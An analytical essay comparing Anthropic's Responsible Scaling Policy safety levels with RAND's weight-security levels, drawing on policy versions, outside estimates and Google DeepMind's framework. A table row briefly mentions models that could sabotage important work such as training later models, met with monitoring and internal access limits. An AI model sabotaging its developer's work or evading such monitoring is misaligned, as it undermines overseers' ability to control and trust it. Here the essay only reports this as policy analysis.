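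### Plans for Anthropic and recommendations for everyone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separated what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table shows the security parts of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry | RAND level named |
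|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside applications and software updates | None |
| Replace the scarce experts whose skills a team would need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model | Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to cause catastrophe with stolen or modified weights | SL4 |
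| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models, the company's monitoring and the level of risk | Limits on what models can reach inside the company; nothing specific on theft | None |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Complete ambitious security research projects; log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats | Weight theft should not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backs the thief | SL4 |

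Anthropic's plan for known weapons goes beyond its recommendation. In 2025, Anthropic described attackers at ASL-2 as "opportunistic", while ASL-3 is also meant to stop organised criminals. Although the recommendation asks a developer for a strong argument that theft won't make individuals and relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, the security it describes sounds closer to SL2 than to SL3.

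For novel weapons, the plan falls short of the recommendation. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but that does not commit it to stopping a state that targets the company. It also plans to identify the most worrying ways someone could make such weapons, and to share with policymakers proposals for detecting and responding to them.

### What Anthropic wrote about SL4

Anthropic first named one of RAND's levels in version 3.0 of the policy. On both novel weapons and automated research, it wrote that the security needed would likely be "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For novel weapons, it added that the level needed depends on the strongest and most plausible attackers outside a credible governance regime. The wording is the same in version 3.4.

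The thresholds attached to SL4 succeed CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, which Anthropic had attached to ASL-4 a year earlier. SL4 now has roughly the role ASL-4 used to have, which gives some support for treating them as equivalent. But "likely" and "roughly" are imprecise, Anthropic changed the thresholds as well as the safeguards, and it never wrote that ASL-4 meant SL4.

Anthropic has stopped defining future ASLs. It still uses the labels for safeguards already in place, but for more capable models it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should make and the attackers it should cover. RAND's levels suit this approach because they are also based on the attacker.

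Anthropic's recommendation on automated research goes beyond what SL4 is meant to provide. Anthropic wants a strong argument that theft won't make even attackers backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 is designed for OC4 operations, but a leading state that made stealing one model a top priority and spent $300 million on it over three years would be running an OC5 operation.

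Anthropic's idea of an industry-wide safety regime could close this gap. Security requirements would depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible regime, so members would not have to guard their weights against each other. SL4 might be more than enough if every leading hacking power joined, but the same rule would lead to SL5 if one stayed out and badly wanted the weights. Anthropic does not explain which situation it assumed when it chose SL4.

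A theft could also matter less if the state already had a model of similar ability, because the state would gain little from the weights. A developer could then argue that the theft had barely changed the risk of catastrophe. That argument would be much weaker if the developer's model were far ahead.

The recommendation on insiders is far stricter than ASL-3. For automated research, Anthropic wants a strong argument that even malicious employees with the most access, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. This covers the disgruntled researcher, a threat Anthropic excluded from ASL-3 in May 2025, but it is only a recommendation.

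### Who has to follow the recommendations

No developer is required to follow these recommendations. Each begins with what "a frontier developer should" argue, and Anthropic says it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following them. It calls them a north star for its own planning and policy work. In the long run, it would like third parties to decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. It suggests that national regulation could eventually provide this oversight, with standards bodies and auditors doing so sooner.

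Anthropic does make some promises that depend on its competitors:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If it has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the recommendations. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
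- **All competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay if it has to.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt a significantly better measure at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

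A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help design novel biological weapons but had not crossed that threshold would not trigger either promise to delay, although Anthropic also recommends SL4 for it.

These promises are weakest in a close race. If a careless competitor is three months behind, Anthropic may not have clear evidence of a lead. The promise about what Anthropic will do when its competitors are careful doesn't apply either, since one careless company rules it out. Anthropic could still pause voluntarily, and says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer, but it has no duty to reach SL4 first.

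The blogger thezvi concluded that the new policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments on model releases. He objected that Anthropic promises a good argument and then "they decide what is a good argument". This criticism is mostly fair to the recommendations, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say in ordinary cases. It is less fair to the promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, because such a delay could hurt the company a lot. Also, if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision to go ahead.

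### Whether SL5's difficulty says anything about ASL-4

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it explained why it no longer promised to meet the higher levels on its own. It had introduced ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but thought the stronger safeguards in its earlier policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". As an example, it cited RAND's statements that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

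This would show that ASL-4 security is impossible only if ASL-4 demanded about as much as SL5. The 2023 sketch gives some support for that, since it mentions prohibitive costs and disloyal employees. Anthropic's more recent statements suggest otherwise. Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 for the two thresholds that have replaced those it once tied to ASL-4, and RAND did not call SL4 "currently not possible".

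RAND's remark is reasonable evidence that Anthropic could not promise the highest conceivable level of security on its own, but weak evidence about ASL-4. Anthropic did not claim that RAND had proved its point. It was discussing the higher ASLs together, including ASL-5, and in 2025 it had said that AI R&D-5 might need more than ASL-4. It also had in mind safeguards against misuse of its models by state-level actors, and RAND's report does not cover such safeguards.

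RAND's SL4 benchmark suggests that the level would be expensive and disruptive. The benchmark's security team of about 100 people would cost $50 million a year, assuming an illustrative $500,000 per person. Anthropic has raised $65 billion in a single funding round, so salaries should not be the main obstacle.

The effect on research is probably a bigger problem. A developer might have to replace machine-learning platforms its researchers use every day, since popular ones would probably fail SL4's software review. Anthropic also sells its models through several cloud companies and would have to arrange much stronger protection in their data centres. The project would therefore probably be slow and costly. RAND's experts disagree about SL4, so it is less certain that the project would work.

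Anthropic's phrase "collective action" also covers different kinds of help. A developer might need intelligence agencies to explain how states attack, or chip makers to build better confidential computing. It could get both even if its competitors did nothing. RAND's remark about the national security community supports the need for such help, but it does not show that other AI companies must improve their security at the same time.

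The case for coordination among developers depends on how much good one company's effort would do. In the table's example, three developers have equally capable models, and a thief needs to steal only one model. The percentages are invented, and the thefts are assumed to be independent.

| Situation | Each developer's chance of losing its weights in a year | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
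|---|---|---|
| No developer improves | 50%, 50%, 50% | 88% |
| One developer improves | 10%, 50%, 50% | 78% |
| All three improve | 10%, 10%, 10% | 27% |

In this example, one careful developer reduces the overall risk only slightly, but pays the full cost and may fall behind. If all three act, the risk drops by more than two thirds. This is a good argument for regulation or an agreement, but it shows only that acting alone may achieve little, not that it is impossible.

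The argument also depends on the models being equally good. If one developer is far ahead, a thief cannot get a comparable model from a competitor, so cutting that developer's risk from 50 to 10 percent has its full effect. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead fits this reasoning.

The announcement is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic wrote in May 2025, when it called its required safeguards achievable with enough investment and planning. The company may have learned since then how difficult they were. It gave other reasons for the change. Governments had moved slowly, and tests had left it unsure whether its models had passed the thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

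### Whether a model has reached a threshold for SL4

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross even AI R&D-4, the lower of the old research thresholds, according to its online record of policy updates. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it wrote that it was restructuring its policy before reaching the higher levels.

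Evidence on biological weapons was also unclear. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. This uncertainty was about biological risk in general, and the threshold for novel weapons is higher than for known ones.

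Anthropic has since revised both thresholds that call for SL4. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The potential damage had to be far greater than that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May 2026, the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds worldwide, so that a well-resourced team could do without one. The potential damage now need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

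The new wording covers less extreme weapons but requires greater capability from the model. A model that greatly helped an expert team but could not replace a specialist the team lacked might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. The recommendation for SL4 would then no longer apply, even though neither the model nor the likely thieves had changed.

Anthropic has clarified or revised the threshold for automated research twice. In version 3.4, Anthropic treats a model as having crossed it in either of these cases:

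- The company's models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic would count the second test as met only if the overall rate of progress sped up. It would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed enough to cancel the gain. This makes sense for a threshold meant to mark the start of runaway progress, but it is less suitable as a guide to security, because a thief with plenty of computing power and fewer constraints might achieve a real acceleration with the same model. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its discussion of what would count as a crossing suggests that it had not declared one by July.

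### What the Risk Reports and the roadmap add

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy requires each report to discuss whether the company thinks it has crossed the relevant thresholds and, "as relevant", whether it meets the matching standards. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it promised more broadly that the reports would address any gaps between its current security and its recommendations to the industry. The policy's wording could allow the company to leave SL4 out of the reports until a model crosses a threshold that calls for it, even though the company's distance from SL4 doesn't depend on what its models can do.

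Anthropic has good reason not to publish every detail, because a list of missing SL4 controls would help the attackers SL4 is meant to stop. It may redact its public reports, though since July it has had to disclose where it has done so. It must also show the full version to at least 200 employees. An outside reviewer must see the report if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Crossing the novel weapons threshold does not by itself trigger this requirement or the promises to delay.

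Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of goals that are not firm commitments. Its most relevant security goal was to launch what Anthropic calls "moonshot R&D" projects, which research unusual ways of protecting its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. Those attackers belong in OC5, so the research goes beyond SL4. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic recorded in the roadmap that it had chosen two projects and begun work on them. It marked the goal complete and replaced it with more detailed goals.

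Anthropic plans to complete the projects rather than to reach a particular security level, and starting a project does not make the weights safer. Outsiders will also find progress hard to judge because Anthropic redacts the public roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All its full-time employees can read the full version.

In *Previous goals*, its archive of former roadmap items, Anthropic marked "World-class internal red-teaming" as complete on October 6, 2026, almost three months before the target date. That work tests whether people can trick a model into giving dangerous help, so it would not stop anyone from stealing the weights.

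## How outsiders have translated between the two scales

Anthropic's main documents on ASL-3 don't give a RAND level for the company's security, so outsiders have estimated it. Someone who puts Anthropic "at SL3" could mean that the ASL-3 standard requires as much protection as SL3, or that the company's defences would stop the attackers RAND assigns to SL3. Either can be true without the other, because a company can fall short of its standard or exceed it. Most published statements are estimates of the security companies have achieved.

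### Estimates of companies' actual security

Jeffrey Ladish gave an early estimate in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Romeo Dean made another in *Security Forecast* (2025), written for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Lisa Thiergart gave a third in *Security* (2025), a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people that wants US developers to have the option of SL5 within three years.

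| Estimate | Companies | Level | Basis | Anthropic's standard at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024 | Most AI developers | Between SL2 and SL3 | An "informed guess" | ASL-2 |
| Dean, for December 2024 | Leading US start-ups "like OpenAI and Anthropic" | Level 2, on his own version of the scale | Too many employees can work with the weights | ASL-2 |
| Dean, for December 2024 | Google | Possibly level 3, on the same version | A more established company | Not applicable |
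| Thiergart, May 2025 | Most frontier developers | Finishing SL2 and moving to SL3 | Her own estimate | ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | The most advanced | Perhaps starting on parts of SL4 | Her own estimate | Not applicable, as she named no company |

Ladish had been one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team. He left in 2022 and said his comments on the company reflected an outsider's understanding. RAND had published only a ten-page interim report when he spoke, so he couldn't compare companies with the full SL3 benchmark. He thought most developers were fairly secure against opportunistic attackers but not fully secure against well-resourced criminals, though this might vary quite a bit by company.

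He also said that Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people. More than a year before it activated ASL-3, the company may therefore already have met the staffing measure that RAND later set for SL3. This is a reason not to infer a level from a single control.

Of the three, only Dean named Anthropic when assigning a level. He assumed that around 1,000 employees at the leading companies could interact with model weights in their daily research, and concluded that weak protection against insiders kept these companies at level 2. Habryka later guessed a far lower number, 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders at Anthropic. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap matters because Dean's conclusion depends heavily on his figure.

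Dean's levels also differ from RAND's. Dean requires a 95 percent chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights in under two months, while RAND requires only that a system "can likely thwart" the attackers. A company that stopped 80 percent of OC3 operations could meet RAND's definition of SL3 but fail Dean's. Dean's time limit is easier to meet, because RAND gives OC3 attackers several months. Dean called his levels WSL1 to WSL5, and RAND adopted the same labels in 2026 for its original levels, so "WSL3" can now refer to either Dean's level or RAND's.

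Dean's estimate is for December 2024, five months before ASL-3, so it isn't evidence that ASL-3 amounts to SL2. He also forecast that the leading US companies would stay at level 2 until 2026. He thought the main obstacle to level 3 was restricting the fast internet connections out of data centres, and he didn't expect companies to have enough incentive to do that until 2026. Anthropic announced its first limits on outgoing data in May 2025, the month after the forecast. That is sooner than Dean expected, but Anthropic called these limits preliminary, so they don't show that it had reached Dean's level 3.

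Thiergart spoke eight days after Anthropic announced it had activated ASL-3. She warned that the levels companies had reached were "of course not publicly stated anywhere", and added that some frontier developers still seemed much lower than the rest. Her work with the industry probably gave her information that other outsiders lack, but nobody can check it. By her estimate, Anthropic was still working towards SL3 when it activated ASL-3 if it was a typical developer, but may already have reached SL3 if it was one of the most advanced.

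There is less doubt at the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practices at frontier AI organisations do not reach SL5.

The estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent. Ladish said that conversations with RAND's authors had influenced him a lot, Dean drew on polls at AI security workshops for several of his forecasts, and Thiergart worked with people from the companies. All three may have been repeating the view of a small professional circle. None of them reported a test of any company's defences.

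### Comparisons of the standards themselves

None of these three equated an ASL with an SL. Ladish, who compared the scales directly, stressed that AI safety levels are about how much capability should trigger a certain level of control, while security levels are about the protection needed against various threats. When he asked for a show of hands, almost everyone in his audience had heard of AI safety levels, but significantly fewer had heard of security levels. People who know only one scale could easily assume that the same number means the same thing on the other.

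METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the security commitments of 11 companies, including Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and Google DeepMind's RAND-based levels, but doesn't convert between them. Its excerpt from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope but leaves out the footnote that limits the phrase to basic insiders. A reader comparing that excerpt with RAND's definition of SL3 would find insiders in both and could reasonably conclude that the levels match.

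Other policies in METR's collection show how misleading matching level numbers can be. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, numbers its security levels from 1 to 4. Its level 2 is meant to make theft "highly unlikely" even by state-sponsored attackers, which is much closer to RAND's SL4 than to SL2. Microsoft doesn't number its levels, but for high-risk models it promises security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". That is almost RAND's definition of SL3, and closer to it than anything in Anthropic's description of ASL-3.

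### Google DeepMind's use of RAND's levels

Google DeepMind states its security recommendations on RAND's scale. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "security level N" means controls generally aligned with RAND's SL N. The company adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its benchmark measures. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) also describes Google DeepMind's levels as mapped to RAND's.

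The framework recommends a security level for each dangerous ability, so a reader can look up which attackers Google DeepMind thinks a developer should stop. The table compares these recommendations with Anthropic's requirements for the most similar abilities. The abilities match only roughly because each company wrote its own thresholds.

| Ability | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) |
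|---|---|---|
| Helping people with modest skills or resources to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 | Level 2+ |
| Greatly assisting high-impact cyber attacks | No threshold | Level 2+ |
| Speeding up AI progress well beyond historical rates | At least ASL-4 security | Level 3 |
| Fully automating the work of AI research teams | No separate threshold | Level 4 |

Google DeepMind reasons that the people a model would help most with weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft "at the level of OC3 groups". Until April 2026 it recommended plain SL2 for models with this ability. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether ASL-3 is the same as SL3 or only a little above SL2. If it is the same as SL3, Anthropic was asking for a full RAND level more than Google DeepMind for a similar danger, but if it is only a little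 above SL2, the two companies were close.

Greenblatt's objection to Anthropic's reasoning about amateurs applies here too, since a more capable group could steal the model and let it spread.

Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's addition to RAND's levels. It adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as dedicated insider risk teams, background checks and a round-the-clock response team. RAND assigns roughly the same attackers to SL3. Google DeepMind seems to expect less success against them than SL3 requires, since it says that the extra measures "address risks" from these attackers, not that they will probably stop them.

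The half-step, level 2+, gives another way to place ASL-3. Google DeepMind doesn't include measures against unilateral access and data exfiltration until level 3, and Anthropic described controls of both kinds when it activated ASL-3. ASL-3 therefore looks stronger than level 2+ against outside attackers. But ASL-3, unlike level 2+, has an exception for insiders with access to the weights, so it isn't stronger in every respect.

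Google DeepMind and Anthropic's disagreement about securing models that speed up AI research is easier to see on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI progress. It expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took only the weights would get less of the benefit. Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security for a dramatic acceleration, and in 2026 it named SL4 in its advice to the industry. Both companies now name SL4 for full automation, but Google DeepMind writes that the whole field must take it on, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to its own recommendations unilaterally.

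Citing a RAND level in a policy still doesn't prove that a company is secure. Google DeepMind's levels are recommendations, which Google DeepMind (2025) described as the minimum that the whole field should apply. The company can go ahead with a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models elsewhere. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomed the move to level 2+ but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The RAND levels give Google DeepMind's readers a clearer idea than Anthropic's readers have of which attackers the company has in mind, but not much more information about whether its defences would work.

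### Where the same-number rule comes from

The rule that ASL-n equals SL-n has no obvious author, but it probably arose largely because the names are similar. In her talk, Thiergart called RAND's scale "the AI security levels", which has the same initials as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Anthropic also credited RAND's researchers in 2023, and RAND wrote that its levels align with existing voluntary policies.

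The rule works only if the numbers on the two scales line up, which a shared history doesn't ensure. Anthropic modeled its levels on biosafety levels, while RAND based its levels on its own tiers of attackers. If RAND had given insiders their own tier instead of grouping them with criminal syndicates, every level above that point would have moved up by one. "SL4" would then mean something different, even though Anthropic's policy would be the same.

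Google DeepMind's security level numbers once differed from RAND's. In an early version of its framework, the company numbered its levels from 0 and described its level 1 as "approximately" RAND's level 3. Anyone who assumed that the same number meant the same security in both systems would have underestimated the company's intended security by about two levels.

### Testing the rule level by level

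The rule is wrong at level 1, because ASL-1 requires no security measures, but this hardly matters, since no frontier developer would aim for ASL-1 or RAND's SL1.

The rule works best at level 2, where both definitions concern opportunistic attackers and the measures overlap heavily. Ladish described SL2 as protection against most opportunistic attacks, such as ransomware and mass phishing, which describes ASL-2 equally well. Dean put Anthropic at level 2 while it was working under ASL-2, but this is limited support for the rule because he was estimating the company's actual security, and Ladish thought that most developers were already somewhat above SL2.

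At level 3, whether the rule gives the right answer depends on the attacker. Ladish's example for SL3 is Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, many of them apparently teenagers, who stole source code from Microsoft and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from Nvidia. They got in by deceiving people and needed no zero-days. The rule is right for groups like this, which both SL3 and ASL-3 are meant to stop, and for a leading intelligence service that mounts a serious operation against one company, which neither is meant to stop.

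Someone using the rule would overestimate ASL-3, without any warning, for a disgruntled researcher with access to the weights, whom Anthropic excluded from the standard's scope in May 2025. The rule may also be wrong for staff at a cloud host. It assumes, too, that activating a standard is the same as reaching a level. There is reason to doubt that, because Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were still on their way to SL3 when Anthropic announced ASL-3.

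There is too little text to test whether ASL-4 matches SL4, because Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4 and its later reference to SL4 is only advice to the industry. Equating the two might be a fair guess about what Anthropic intended, but there is no list of attackers or measures to check it against.

### When the rule is good enough

The rule is still a useful first approximation. It puts the levels in the right order and corrects what is probably the most dangerous misunderstanding, that a company with "level 3" security can keep out any government that wants its models. Its largest known error concerns insiders, so a journalist with one sentence to explain ASL-3 could fairly write that it is roughly comparable to RAND's SL3 against outside attackers but weaker against insiders.

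The rule is also better than no comparison. A policymaker who reads that Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ and Anthropic requires ASL-3 needs some idea of which is stricter. Under the rule, Anthropic's requirement appears stricter, and the published measures against outside attackers support that ranking.

The rule is not good enough for decisions that depend on whether a company has reached a level. Thiergart suggested that governments could reward security at SL4 and SL5 with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Suppose a government offered cheaper power at SL3 instead, and accepted ASL-3 as equivalent. Anthropic could qualify on the decision of its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, without having to protect the weights from its own researchers. A competitor that applied for SL3 directly might have to show that its defences would stop both a criminal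 syndicate and a disgruntled employee, and could fail even if its security were better than Anthropic's.
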